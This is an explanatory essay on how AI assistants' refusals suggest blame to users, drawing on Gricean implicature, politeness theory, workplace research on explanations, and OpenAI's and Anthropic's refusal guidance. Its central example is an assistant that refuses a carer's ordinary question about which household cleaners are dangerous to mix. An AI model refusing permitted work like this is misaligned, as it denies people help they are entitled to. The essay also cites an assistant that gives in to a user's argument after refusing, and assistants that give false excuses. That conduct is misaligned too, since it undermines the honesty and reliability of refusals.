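# Cancelling the implicatures of refusals with explanations and reassurance

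## What a refusal suggests, and how a suggestion is cancelled

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests. Developers train them to do so where an answer might help someone cause harm, and an assistant may also decline because it lacks the means to do what the user wants. A refusal, like any other reply, can suggest more than it states. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) introduced the term implicature for something a speaker suggests without saying it. He also observed that speakers can cancel an implicature, or take it back, by adding a few words. A developer can train an assistant to add such words to its refusals, but it is harder to determine how much they help.

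A carer clearing out the cupboard under a client's sink asks an assistant which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The assistant replies, "I can't help with that."

This is a bare refusal, one that gives no reason, and she can explain it in several ways. She may think that the question was wrong to ask, or that the assistant suspects her of wanting to make a poisonous gas. She may also think that the developer has put the whole topic off limits for every user and purpose, or that the assistant lacks the knowledge or the ability to look it up. An unwanted inference is a conclusion that a user draws from a refusal and that the developer did not want her to draw. The first two explanations are the obvious examples, but the last can be one too. If the carer wrongly concludes that the assistant can't answer, she may stop asking it about safety altogether.

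When assistants give reasons for refusing, the reasons largely match her list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and sorted the refusals by rationale. Ethics-based refusals appeal to harm, illegality or the act being unacceptable. Policy-based refusals cite the system's own rules or guidelines, and capacity-based ones cite a lack of tools, data or skill. Bare refusals, which give no reason, made up 23% of the total. None of these rationales is about the person asking, so users who feel under suspicion have mostly inferred it.

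### How the carer reaches her conclusion

Grice started from the idea that conversation is ordinarily a joint undertaking. People expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, which he called the Cooperative Principle. He divided the more specific maxims under it into four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires (and, he added with some hesitation, no more). Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Relation has the single maxim "be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice saw these as practical expectations rather than etiquette, like those people have when they work together on other tasks. For example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four.

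An implicature arises when the hearer has to assume something the speaker hasn't said in order to keep regarding the speaker as cooperative. In a well-known example from Grice, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implicates that the garage is open, or might be, and has petrol to sell, because his answer would be irrelevant if he didn't think so.

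Grice gave a general pattern for working out an implicature, and the carer's route to the first conclusion on her list, that her request was wrong, fits it fairly well:

1. The assistant has replied that it cannot help.
2. It is still taking part in the conversation. It answered her earlier questions about cleaning, and it has answered this one with a sentence that addresses it.
3. Yet the reply falls short of the first maxim of Quantity. She needed either the information or some indication of why she was not getting it.
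4. Ignorance does not explain the shortfall. Manufacturers print such warnings on the bottles, and the assistant copes with far harder questions.
5. The reply makes sense if the assistant is treating her question as one that nobody ought to ask.
6. Whoever designed the reply could foresee that she would think of this, and added nothing to stop her.
7. So the reply suggests that her request was wrong.

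Two more of Grice's examples are similar. In the first, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and praises only his English and his attendance. The reader reasons that the tutor must know more about the pupil and must know that the reader wants more, so he must be holding back something he would rather not write down, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. In the second, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest remarks on the delightful weather. By ignoring the insult, the second guest implicates that nobody should discuss it, and perhaps that the first guest has committed a social gaffe. The carer is in the first guest's position, except that she has no idea what she did.

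Step 2 is open to challenge because Grice allowed that a speaker may opt out of the maxims by making it plain that he is unwilling to cooperate. His example, "my lips are sealed", sounds very like a refusal from an AI assistant. If the assistant has opted out completely, the carer has no cooperative behaviour to explain and the derivation cannot start. But the assistant has opted out only of answering. It can still take her next question, and it could have given a reason in one more sentence. Hearers also draw inferences from what a speaker says even when his cooperation is in doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery, and the defendant answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implicates that he was not in the bank, though nobody in the courtroom need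 presume that he is being cooperative.

Much more depends on step 4. Suppose the carer thinks that the assistant knows little chemistry. Her case then resembles another of Grice's, in which a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is too vague to be useful, and the best explanation is that the speaker didn't know anything more exact. By the same reasoning, the carer would conclude that the assistant doesn't know which products are dangerous. If she had worded her question clumsily, and asked which products give off gas, she might conclude instead that the assistant suspects her. Grice accepted that several explanations may each restore the assumption of cooperation. He held that the speaker then implicates the whole disjunction (this, or that, or the other), and that the implicature is indeterminate if the list is open. So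 if the assistant adds words to its refusal that rule out one explanation, the others remain possible and may well seem more likely.

Strictly speaking, "implicature" may also be the wrong word for what the carer infers. Allott's *Conversational Implicature* (2018) notes that hearers can infer things the speaker had no intention of communicating, such as the speaker's place of origin or state of health. Only what the speaker openly means to convey counts as an implicature. By this definition, a developer who never meant to accuse the carer has not implicated an accusation, and it is unclear what an AI system itself can intend. The distinction makes little difference to the carer, who reasons as she would about a person behind a counter and draws an unwanted inference whether or not it is an implicature.

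### Grice's test

Grice (1978), in *Further notes on logic and conversation*, set out the test in two parts. Suppose an utterance seems to implicate that *p*. The implicature is explicitly cancellable if the speaker can acceptably add "but not *p*" or "I do not mean to imply that *p*". It is contextually cancellable if someone could say the same words in some other situation without implicating that *p*.

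The suggestion in the garage example can be cancelled both explicitly and contextually. In *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, Walczak (2016) cancels it explicitly by having the passer-by say that there is a garage round the corner and then add that it is closed. Davies, in *Entailments Are Cancellable*, uses the other formula, in which the speaker adds that he does not mean to imply that the garage sells petrol. For contextual cancellation, Walczak imagines a hearer who only wants to know where she can find a garage. The same sentence then gives her the location and suggests nothing about petrol.

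The two explicit formulas give the driver different information. He learns a fact about the garage from "But it's closed", and can stop walking. "I don't mean to imply that it sells petrol" is only about the speaker's intentions, so he still has to find out whether the garage sells petrol.

Contrast an entailment, a proposition that must be true if what the speaker said is true. "Monroe is a bachelor" entails that Monroe is an unmarried man, and anyone who adds "but he is married" has contradicted himself. Allott shows the difference within a single conversation. Benjamin asks Amelia whether she is having some of the chocolate cake, and she replies that she is on a diet, which implicates that she is not. She can go on to say that she will have some anyway. What she cannot do is go on to say that she is not on a diet, because that is the very thing she has just asserted. (Davies disputes the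 general rule, on the ground that added words can change what a context-sensitive word such as "local" meant in the first place, but the carer's case does not turn on any such word.)

Rephrasing, however, usually does not remove an implicature. If Amelia had said that she was following a strict regime of low-calorie food, Benjamin would have drawn the same conclusion about the cake. Grice called this property nondetachability and made an exception only for implicatures that depend on how something is said. A developer who replaces "I can't help with that" with "I'm unable to assist with this request" therefore changes very little, because the carer's reasoning started from the missing answer and the missing reason, and the new wording supplies neither.

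### Cancelling the suggestion in a refusal

Having said that it can't help, the assistant would contradict itself if it went straight on to list every dangerous combination. But it can cancel the suggestion that the request was wrong without contradicting itself, by saying, "I can't help with that, but I don't mean to imply that there is anything wrong with your question." An addition like this, which denies the unwanted inference, is a reassurance.

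Reassurances come in the same two strengths as the remarks about the garage. "There is nothing wrong with your question" commits the assistant to a claim about the question. "I don't mean to imply that there is anything wrong with your question" is weaker, because a speaker could say it truthfully while thinking the question is a bad one. Neither addresses suspicion of the carer herself, so a carer who wonders whether the assistant thinks she is a poisoner could accept that the question is innocent in general and still wonder.

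An explained refusal, one that states a reason, acts on a different step of the inference than reassurance does. Reassurance supplies the explicit word that was missing at step 6 and so stops the carer's train of thought, while a reason makes step 5 unnecessary. If the assistant says, "I can't help with that, because I have no reliable information about household chemicals", it gives the carer an explanation that involves no fault of hers, without mentioning fault, and she no longer needs the one she had constructed.

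What the refusal suggests then depends on the reason the assistant gives. Li and colleagues draw on earlier work about how people account for their behaviour, which holds that citing inability places responsibility on the speaker, citing an outside constraint places it on some authority, and citing moral norms places it on the person who asked. "I'm not allowed to discuss mixing chemicals" moves the responsibility to the company, but it also confirms that the topic is off limits and may leave the carer wondering why. "I can't help with that, because this request is harmful" asserts the suggestion instead of cancelling it. If the assistant then added that it did not mean to imply that the request was harmful, it would contradict itself, as Amelia did when she announced a diet and immediately denied it.

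Contextual cancellation requires the same words in another setting. Suppose the carer types her question by mistake into the chat window of a dental practice, where the assistant only handles appointments. "I can't help with that" now suggests only that she has come to the wrong place. The derivation fails at step 4, because a lack of ability is enough to explain the reply. This doesn't help the carer who received the refusal from a general assistant, but it shows that the accusation is not part of what the words themselves mean. A developer who wanted to use this would have to change the setting in advance, for instance with a notice that the assistant does not answer questions about chemicals.

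So the suggestion of fault is cancellable both ways, but Grice did not regard passing this test as decisive proof that an implicature is present. Two people who both know that a tie is medium green may say "It is light green now" as they hold it to the lamp, and neither takes the other to mean that the tie has changed colour. People who know that Macbeth was hallucinating can say that he saw Banquo, although Banquo was not there. In each case, the speakers' shared knowledge lets them drop part of the words' ordinary meaning, yet that part was never an implicature. *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) accordingly treats the test as a way of ruling implicatures out. A suggestion that fails it is not an implicature, while one that passes may or may not be. Philosophers also dispute whether every implicature can be explicitly cancelled in the situation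 where it arises. Allott reports that for positive proof Grice required a derivation showing how the implicature could have arisen. In the carer's case, the derivation is the seven steps, which are only as good as her beliefs about what the assistant knows and what its makers intended.

The test has another limit that matters more to a developer. Walczak argues that both kinds of cancellation are thought experiments theorists use to classify meanings, and that they do not involve speakers in actual conversations. Whether or not that is right, a cancellation is "admissible" if the added words do not contradict the refusal. It may settle what the speaker is still committed to, but the hearer does not have to believe it. The test therefore does not show whether the carer, who has already formed a view of why she was refused, will change her mind when she reads a sentence denying that view.

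## The case for giving reasons and reassurance

The carer will look for a reason for the refusal whether or not the assistant gives one. Research on attribution, or how people assign causes to events, indicates that they are more inclined to ask why when an outcome is unwelcome or unexpected, and a refusal to answer an everyday safety question is both. She probably knows little about how developers train assistants but a good deal about how people behave when they disapprove of a question, so if the assistant gives no reason, she is apt to assume that it disapproves.

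Supporters of explained refusals think the assistant should give its reason before the user invents one. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) cites the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968), who used "account" to mean a statement that explains unexpected or improper behaviour. They argued that accounts prevent conflict by "verbally bridging the gap between action and expectation". The carer expected an answer and did not get one. A reason would bridge that gap and give her an alternative to the explanation she was about to invent.

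### Why a refusal threatens face

Face is the public self-image that people try to protect in conversation, and lose when they "lose face". The sociologist Erving Goffman defined it in 1967 as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. Linguists at Lancaster University point out that what a person can claim about herself depends on what others assume about her, so face involves more than wanting others to think well of us. The carer wrote as a conscientious worker clearing out a cupboard and supposed that she would come across that way, but the refusal makes her doubt it.

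Brown and Levinson (1987) based a theory of politeness on two kinds of face. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. eLanguages' *social interaction and face* connects positive face with agreement and solidarity, and negative face with deference and respect. A refusal threatens both. According to Li and colleagues, it rejects something the requester has openly said she expected and restricts what she can do next.

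These two threats need different repairs. If the assistant only directs the carer to the warnings on the bottles, she can get on with the cupboard, but she still doesn't know whether her question was acceptable. If it only tells her that the question was sensible, she feels better but still doesn't know which bottles to keep apart.

In *Refusal Strategies*, Salazar Campillo, Safont-Jordà and Codina-Espurz (2009) note that many have accused Brown and Levinson's face theory of ethnocentric bias, and that others think the participants in a conversation decide what counts as polite in it. The argument for explaining refusals still holds, because it depends only on the claim that people who ask for help mind when the reply seems to disapprove of them. But a developer with users in many countries can't count on one form of softening to suit them all.

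### How people soften a refusal

People usually agree to a request at once, but tend to hesitate and hedge when they refuse. CARLA's *Refusals*, a guide from a language-research centre, suggests that hearers probably infer from the delay that the speaker has a good reason and might have agreed if it had been possible. An assistant's refusals usually arrive as fast as its other replies, so the assistant has to convey this in words.

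The guide sets out the best-known classification of such words, which Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. Direct refusals are phrases like "no" and "I can't". Indirect refusals include expressions of regret, reasons ("I have a headache"), alternatives ("Why don't you ask someone else?") and promises to accept next time. Adjuncts are remarks that accompany a refusal but would not be refusals on their own, such as "That's a good idea". The classification also includes unkind ways to refuse, such as making the requester feel guilty or attacking the request.

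The order of a refusal's parts varies between cultures. Takahashi and Beebe, in *The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, had 80 people write refusals for 12 situations. Americans and Japanese people writing in Japanese both gave a reason when they turned down a friend's dinner invitation. The Americans typically began with something positive, then expressed regret, gave an excuse and finished with thanks. The Japanese group often began with an apology and went straight on to the excuse.

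So do most people in the studies that Salazar Campillo and colleagues review. When American, Lao and Turkish speakers refused in English, reasons were the commonest strategy in all three groups and regret came second. Mexican speakers of Spanish said in interviews afterwards that they had felt compelled to justify themselves. In another study, researchers telephoned students and asked them to take part in an experiment on reactions to electric shock. Of the resulting refusals, 44% took the form "I can't" or something like it, and 33% named an obstacle such as work. Only 9% were a plain "no" or its equivalent. "I can't help with that" is therefore an ordinary enough way to begin refusing. What makes the assistant's version odd is that it stops there. (Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires and role-plays. It shows what people think a refusal calls for, which may differ from what comforts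 the person who hears it.)

According to CARLA, refusal strategies reassure the hearer that the speaker still approves of her. Yet the classification has no entry for denying that the request was wrong. People mostly convey approval by giving a reason, expressing regret or saying something nice about the idea. The strategy closest to a reassurance is the one Beebe and her co-authors call letting the other person off the hook. In one of Takahashi and Beebe's situations, a cleaning woman who has broken a vase offers to pay for it, and her employer has to refuse. The Americans wrote something like "That's okay" and then explained. The Japanese tended to add a maxim, for instance that things with shapes eventually break, before telling her once more to forget it. Such words suit a woman who fears that the damage matters, but the carer has broken nothing and lacks an explanation.

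### Where a reason puts the responsibility

Some explanations would make matters worse, because a reason assigns responsibility. Li and colleagues take this idea from Scott and Lyman and from Bernard Weiner's work on attribution. Citing inability or company rules puts no responsibility on the carer, but citing a moral objection does, because it implies that she proposed an act that a moral norm condemns and that any decent person would have refused her.

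Research on accounts divides them slightly differently, by whether the speaker admits that something bad happened and whether he accepts responsibility for it. In an excuse, he admits that the event is bad but denies that it is his fault. In a justification, he accepts responsibility but denies that the event is as bad as it looks, often by appealing to a higher value. In an apology, he admits that the event is bad and accepts responsibility for it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a scale on which apologies do the most to calm a conflict and excuses do less, while justifications tend to make it worse because they challenge the other person's view of what happened.

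On this division, lack of information and a company rule are both excuses. An assistant that gives either one admits that it is a pity to send the carer away but denies that it chose to. "It would be wrong to help with this" is a justification, and so is the milder "This information could help someone hurt people". A developer who wants refusals to include reasons therefore has to choose which kind, and supporters of explained refusals have evidence for preferring excuses.

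### What research on explained decisions has found

Most of that evidence comes from workplaces, where managers refuse requests, cut pay and turn down applicants. In an early experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, Bies and Shapiro gave MBA students several cases of questionable conduct by a manager. Half also read an excuse for the conduct, and they judged the manager fairer than the other students did. In a follow-up closer to the carer's situation, students recalled a time when their own boss had denied a request. Those who thought the boss's explanation more adequate found the boss fairer and reported less anger and resentment. Causation could run the other way in the follow-up, since people who like their boss may remember the explanation more favourably, but the first experiment doesn't have this problem.

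*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and how they responded to it. The benefit was greater when the outcome was unfavourable. According to PLANSPONSOR's report on the study, *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications* (2003), employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if management explained it adequately. Retaliation in this research includes anger, blame and complaints as well as theft. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009), a later meta-analysis of 26 samples with 3,481 people, found that explanations also improved job applicants' sense of fairness. The effect was larger in real hiring than in the laboratory, so it is less likely to be an artefact of artificial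 experiments.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses worked better than justifications, as they had predicted from fairness theory, a theory of blame. As Shaw and James describe the theory in *Curiosity as a moderator of explanation effects on counterproductive outcomes*, people ask whether they would have been better off had things gone differently, whether the authority could have acted differently, and whether it should have. They become angry or retaliate when they answer yes to all three. A believable excuse persuades them that the authority couldn't have acted differently, while a justification concedes that it could have and leaves them to judge whether it should have. If the assistant really has no information about household chemicals, the carer has no reason to blame it. If it tells her that the information might help a poisoner, she can object that manufacturers print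 it on the bottles.

Customers do not always react as employees do. Conlon and Murray studied companies' replies to written complaints and found that customers reacted better when the company took responsibility, through an apology or a justification, than when it offered an excuse. They attributed this to complainants having already decided who was to blame. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that the best kind of account may depend on what the person is still deciding. A justification may work while she is deciding whether anyone has wronged her, an excuse while she is deciding whom to blame, and an apology after that. They admit that people may pass through these stages quickly. A first refusal from an assistant probably reaches the carer early enough for an excuse to help, but after the third she may, like Conlon and Murray's customers, have already decided who is to blame.

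Excuses also have to be good. In *Explanations*, a study of how companies make up for poor service, apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was of high quality. In *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, Shapiro (1991) told people that someone had deceived them, and found that the effect of an explanation depended partly on how adequate they judged it and how honest they thought the explainer was. An inadequate explanation can be worse than none. Bobocel and Farrell found that observers judged a company's diversity policy more unfair when it came with a poor excuse than when it came with no explanation.

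Several of the conditions that make explanations successful are hard for an AI assistant to meet. Specific explanations satisfy people more than vague ones. Spoken explanations also satisfy people more than written ones, partly because listeners judge sincerity from the voice and face, but an assistant usually answers in writing. Trust also matters. Nurses in a reorganising hospital were more likely to believe management's explanation if they were already on good terms with their employer and if their colleagues believed it. Black respondents who read about the mistreatment of a Black employee thought it just as unfair when an excuse was given, and the researchers attributed this partly to the respondents' own experience of injustice. Users who are often treated with suspicion may also be unmoved by an assistant's excuse, though they are the people a bare refusal is most likely to hurt.

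Some people do not want an explanation. Shaw and James promised undergraduates two points of course credit, cut this to one when the students arrived, and explained the cut either specifically or vaguely, in speech or in writing. They measured the students' anger, anxiety and work on two tasks, and gave them a chance to steal an expensive-looking pen. Good explanations helped curious students more than incurious ones. These explanations even made incurious students' reactions worse, which Shaw and James had not predicted.

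A more serious gap between this research and the carer's case is that the studies mostly measured whether employees blamed the boss, whereas an unwanted inference such as "my request was wrong" is about whether the assistant blames the user. People can accept that the decision-maker did nothing wrong and still think they themselves are at fault. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that applicants who received an adequate explanation for a rejection sometimes lost confidence in their own abilities, presumably because a fair process left them with only themselves to blame. Laid-off workers who had belonged to a programme that encouraged open communication with management considered the process fairer and also blamed themselves more, although few blamed themselves much.

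The finding doesn't show that explained refusals increase self-blame in general. An applicant who learns that the selection was fair also learns something about his own performance, but a carer doesn't learn anything about hers from being told that the assistant has no data on cleaning products. The finding does mean that users can consider a refusal fair and still feel at fault, so a developer who wants to prevent self-blame has to measure it separately.

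### A reason compared with a reassurance

A reason gives the carer a different explanation for the assistant's refusal, while a reassurance denies the explanation she already has without offering another. People who give advice on refusing well often recommend a kind and informative reply as if being kind and being informative were the same thing.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the bare refusal the carer considers four explanations, only one of which can be right. She gives a 40% chance that her question was wrong, 20% that the assistant suspects her, 25% that the topic is off limits for everyone and 15% that the assistant doesn't know. The first two explanations, which are unfavourable to her, add up to 60%. The assistant then adds that there is nothing wrong with her question, and she is 80% sure that this is true. The chance that her question was wrong falls to 20%. The other three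 explanations share the remaining 80% in their old proportions, so the chance that the assistant suspects her rises to about 27%. The total for the two unfavourable explanations therefore falls only to about 47%.

If the assistant had instead said that it had no reliable information, and she had been just as sure that this was true, the accusing explanations would have fallen to about 14%. The reason would have done as much good as the reassurance even if she had thought it had only a one-in-three chance of being true.

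A broader reassurance would narrow the difference. If the assistant denied both that the question was wrong and that it suspected her, and she was 80% sure of the whole denial, the probability she gave to the accusing explanations would fall to 20%. The case for reasons then depends on whether she would find a reason easier to believe. She can at least check a reason, by asking the assistant something else about bleach and seeing whether it can answer. She can't check a reassurance, because it is about what the assistant or its developer thinks of her. Checking can also expose a false reason. If the assistant explained the chemistry of bleach to her yesterday, she will recognise "I have no reliable information" as an inadequate excuse, and may wonder what it is covering up.

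The four explanations aren't mutually exclusive either. An assistant could lack the information and also think the question is a bad one, so giving the first as its reason doesn't rule out the second. But a carer who has been given one believable reason has little cause to look for another.

Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people a negative outcome, either with no message or with a polite message or apology that had no substantive content. People who received the empty message perceived more unfairness, and more intent to manipulate them, than those who received no message. These messages were not quite reassurances in the sense used here, because they didn't deny anything about the recipient. But "there is nothing wrong with your question" also adds warmth to a refusal without explaining it, so a developer who adds reassurance alone risks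 a similar reaction.

Warmth does help when it comes with a reason. In a series of experiments, Greenberg found that detailed information and visible concern for the recipient each made an explanation more effective, and that their effects added up. Supporters of explained refusals can therefore recommend both, as long as the reassurance doesn't replace the reason. An assistant might tell the carer, "I can't tell you which products are dangerous to mix, because I have no reliable information about household chemicals. It's a sensible thing to check before you move the bottles." The second sentence reassures her as people usually do, by approving of the question, and doesn't mention any suspicion. Researchers have begun to test whether AI users respond to such replies as employees do.

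### The cost of softening

Li and colleagues note that softening a refusal protects the hearer's face but somewhat damages the speaker's. The speaker admits to a weakness if he pleads inability, or to not being in charge if he blames a rule. Bobocel and her co-workers asked people to imagine that their manager had denied them a request. When the manager shifted responsibility to others, participants found him friendlier and more likeable but a weaker leader. Even if an assistant may have no face to lose, its developer does, and a company that sells a capable product won't want it to plead ignorance repeatedly. This gives developers a motive to prefer moral reasons, which don't hurt the company's image and put the blame on the user.

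Softening can also hide the refusal. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz's classification includes indefinite replies, changes of topic and postponements such as "I'll think about it", which work only if the hearer recognises them as refusals. Takahashi and Beebe tell a story in which President Nixon asked the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, to restrict fabric exports to the United States. Sato answered "Zensho shimasu", which was translated as "I'll take care of it". Japanese politicians use the phrase as a polite refusal, but Nixon took it as a promise and was very angry when nothing happened.

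This is a good objection to vagueness, but a refusal can be gentle without being vague. In one of CARLA's examples, a boss asks an employee to stay until 9 p.m. The employee begins with "I'd really like to", apologises and mentions other plans. But the refusal is clear, because the employee also says "I can't" near the beginning and "I really can't stay" at the end. The assistant's reply to the carer needs an equally plain sentence. If it only says gently that most cleaners are safe when people follow the label, she may take that for an answer and pour two half-full bottles of cleaner into one.

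## The case for short refusals, and what developers tell their models

People who favour short refusals think the assistant should tell the carer that it won't answer, suggest somewhere else to look if it can, and stop. They can accept that she expects a reason, but they worry that the reasons an AI assistant is likely to give will offend her more than getting no reason would.

### How a reason can make a refusal worse

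Giving a reason for a refusal can sound like a lecture. Suppose the assistant tells the carer, "I can't help with that, because mixing cleaning products can release toxic gas, and people's safety has to come first." This is all true, but she asked because she already knew it, and Grice's maxims explain why hearing it would annoy her. People don't normally tell others what they obviously know, so she will look for a further point in the remark, most likely that she needed reminding that safety matters. The explanation therefore suggests that she is careless.

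A reason can also mention a harm that the user never had in mind. "I can't help anyone make poisonous gas" would alert the carer to a suspicion she might not have thought of. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants content that makes a competitor look bad. It rejects the reply "Sorry, I can't help with spreading negative or false information" because the user hadn't asked for anything false. That reply is only ten words long, so a short refusal can still accuse the user.

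Users can dispute a reason, too. The carer might point out that manufacturers print the same warnings on the bottles, and the assistant would then have to give way, defend itself or repeat itself. If it gives way to good arguments, its limits depend on how well people argue, and someone who wants to make poisonous gas has more reason to prepare an argument than a carer who is clearing out a cupboard. In one of OpenAI's examples of bad responses, a user questions an assistant's refusal to write erotica, and the assistant concedes that the user has "made a really good case" and starts the story. A bare refusal gives people less to argue with, although they can still ask why. Detailed reasons may also show people with bad intentions where a system's safeguards are.

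Finally, explanations take time to read. OpenAI tells its models to avoid needless disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, and to apologise only once, partly because users may find such remarks condescending.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has published several versions of the Model Spec since 2024, and its advice on refusals has changed a good deal. Much of that advice consists of sample replies, usually a good one beside a bad one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these samples cover cases near important decision boundaries and demonstrate the style it wants. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to apply up to three months ahead, so the samples show how it wants its models to behave and are only indirect evidence of how they do behave.

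The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, released in May 2024 alongside *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), favoured very short refusals. The rule, as the programming-education site FavTutor summarised it at the time, was that the model should assume the best intentions, keep a refusal to one sentence, never preach, and acknowledge that the request may have nuances it doesn't understand. That acknowledgement comes closer to a reassurance than anything in OpenAI's later rule on refusals, but it is hard to fit into the same sentence as the refusal.

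In one example from that draft, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading erotica with a spouse, learns that it is, and asks why the assistant won't help write some. OpenAI's preferred answer in 2024 was a one-line apology that the assistant couldn't answer that question. The bad answer defended the restriction. OpenAI explained that a model would ideally tell the user which rule applied, factually and without condescension. But models at the time didn't reliably have accurate information about their own abilities or OpenAI's rules and might give a false explanation, so OpenAI wanted them not to explain. This argument for brevity is separate from the one about preaching, and it weakens as models' information about their rules improves.

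OpenAI released the second version of its Model Spec in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described one chapter, "Stay in bounds", as covering all the reasons for which OpenAI wanted its models to refuse. Users could now look up the possible reasons in one place, even if the assistant gave none. Refusals were still brief, normally an apology and a statement that the assistant couldn't help. OpenAI warned against judgemental language, such as calling the request harmful, but let the assistant cite a rule or suggest an alternative where this wouldn't sound preachy.

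It also required the assistant to make clear what it was leaving out. In one sample, a user asks for a translation of a passage that includes chemical quantities for something illicit. The good reply leaves out the quantities and mentions the omission, while the bad reply presents the partial translation as complete.

By October 2025 OpenAI had made it normal practice for the assistant to explain briefly why it can't give a full answer and then provide as much permissible help as it can. OpenAI had announced this change that August in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, as part of a new way of training GPT-5. If the user has openly stated an illicit purpose, however, the assistant should simply refuse, with something like "Sorry, I can't help with" and the name of the task. It must never preach or comment on itself with phrases such as "I regret to inform you".

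Two of the October 2025 samples show that preachiness has little to do with length. If a user asks for a graphic sex scene, the assistant may reply, "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content", and offer a toned-down version. It may not reply, "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", which OpenAI thinks might come across as judgemental. The refusals are seven and eight words long, but the second distances the assistant from the request instead of naming the kind of writing it can't produce.

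The other sample is a request for racist jokes. The good reply refuses in 18 words, including the reason that the assistant doesn't write content that insults people over race or ethnicity, and then offers other jokes. The bad reply uses 20 words to say it can't "in good conscience condone racism", recommend kindness and propose celebrating diversity. Both give a moral reason of sorts, but the good reply describes what the assistant does and doesn't write, while the bad one treats the user as someone who needs moral instruction. The good reply does call the jokes racist, but the user used the word first.

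OpenAI also reversed its verdict on the erotica example. It now labeled "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" a bad reply because it "refuses to engage". In the good reply, the assistant looks up the rule and tells the user that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit sexually explicit content. The assistant adds that OpenAI has considered changing this, and offers to critique the user's own stories. Because it looks up the rule, it no longer has to guess, which was the problem OpenAI had raised in 2024.

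The reply that defends the restriction on its merits was still wrong. In the terms of research on accounts, OpenAI had come to prefer an excuse ("the policy doesn't allow it") to a justification ("there are strong reasons for this"), a preference the workplace studies would support. The assistant gives this fuller reason only when the user asks, which may be why OpenAI lets it mention company policy despite banning it from commenting on itself.

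Some evidence suggests that a developer can train a model not to sound judgemental. *SpecEval* (2025) compared the behaviour of 16 models from six developers with the developers' published guidelines. OpenAI's models followed the guidelines on avoiding judgemental refusals comparatively well, but did worse on some others, such as those on political manipulation and regulated advice.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. It kept stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. The refusal rule had been a guideline, OpenAI's term for a weaker default, and was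 listed with rules on tone and formatting, the part of the Spec most likely to be cut. Neither the Newsroom America article nor Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) mentions the rule, so it is unclear how much of its wording OpenAI kept.

The reasons behind the rule survived the update better than the style guidance did. Under the principles of honesty and transparency, models should be truthful about what they know and do, which would include admitting that they have left something out. Human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose, which is easier for someone who knows why she was refused. OpenAI now lets the user's preferences settle questions like how long a refusal should be. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to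 the old one, but he objects to treating passages such as "love humanity" as mere style. The same objection could be made to treating the rule against preaching as style, because a preachy refusal contains an accusation.

### Anthropic's prompts and constitution

For a time, Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted less explanation in refusals than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation in its chat products. In the prompt for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to explain why it couldn't or wouldn't help, or what the request might lead to, because it thought users would find this "preachy and annoying". Claude was to offer alternatives if it could, and otherwise keep its reply to one or two sentences.

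OpenAI had objected to reasons that sound judgemental or might be false, but this instruction ruled out all reasons, even ones nobody could find preachy, such as a lack of information about household chemicals. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, from which one can guess that somebody once did something stupid, and observes that a prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do. If that is true of this instruction, earlier versions of Claude had probably been giving users unwelcome accounts of what their requests might lead to, and a total ban was a quick way to stop it.

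Even under this prompt, if Claude would do only part of a task, it had to say clearly at the start of its reply which part it was declining. It also had to assume an ambiguous request was legal and legitimate whenever it could be read that way.

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, no longer includes the ban on reasons or the line about preachiness. Its section on refusals deals mainly with which topics call for care. Under its remaining advice on manner, Claude can keep a conversational tone while it declines, and it shouldn't use bullet points when it has decided not to help, because the extra care may soften the blow. Anthropic rewrites these prompts often. *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, a timeline that begins in July 2024, records repeated expansions and reorganisations, and Willison found further changes in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The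 2025 ban is therefore better evidence of a problem Anthropic had at the time than of a settled view about reasons.

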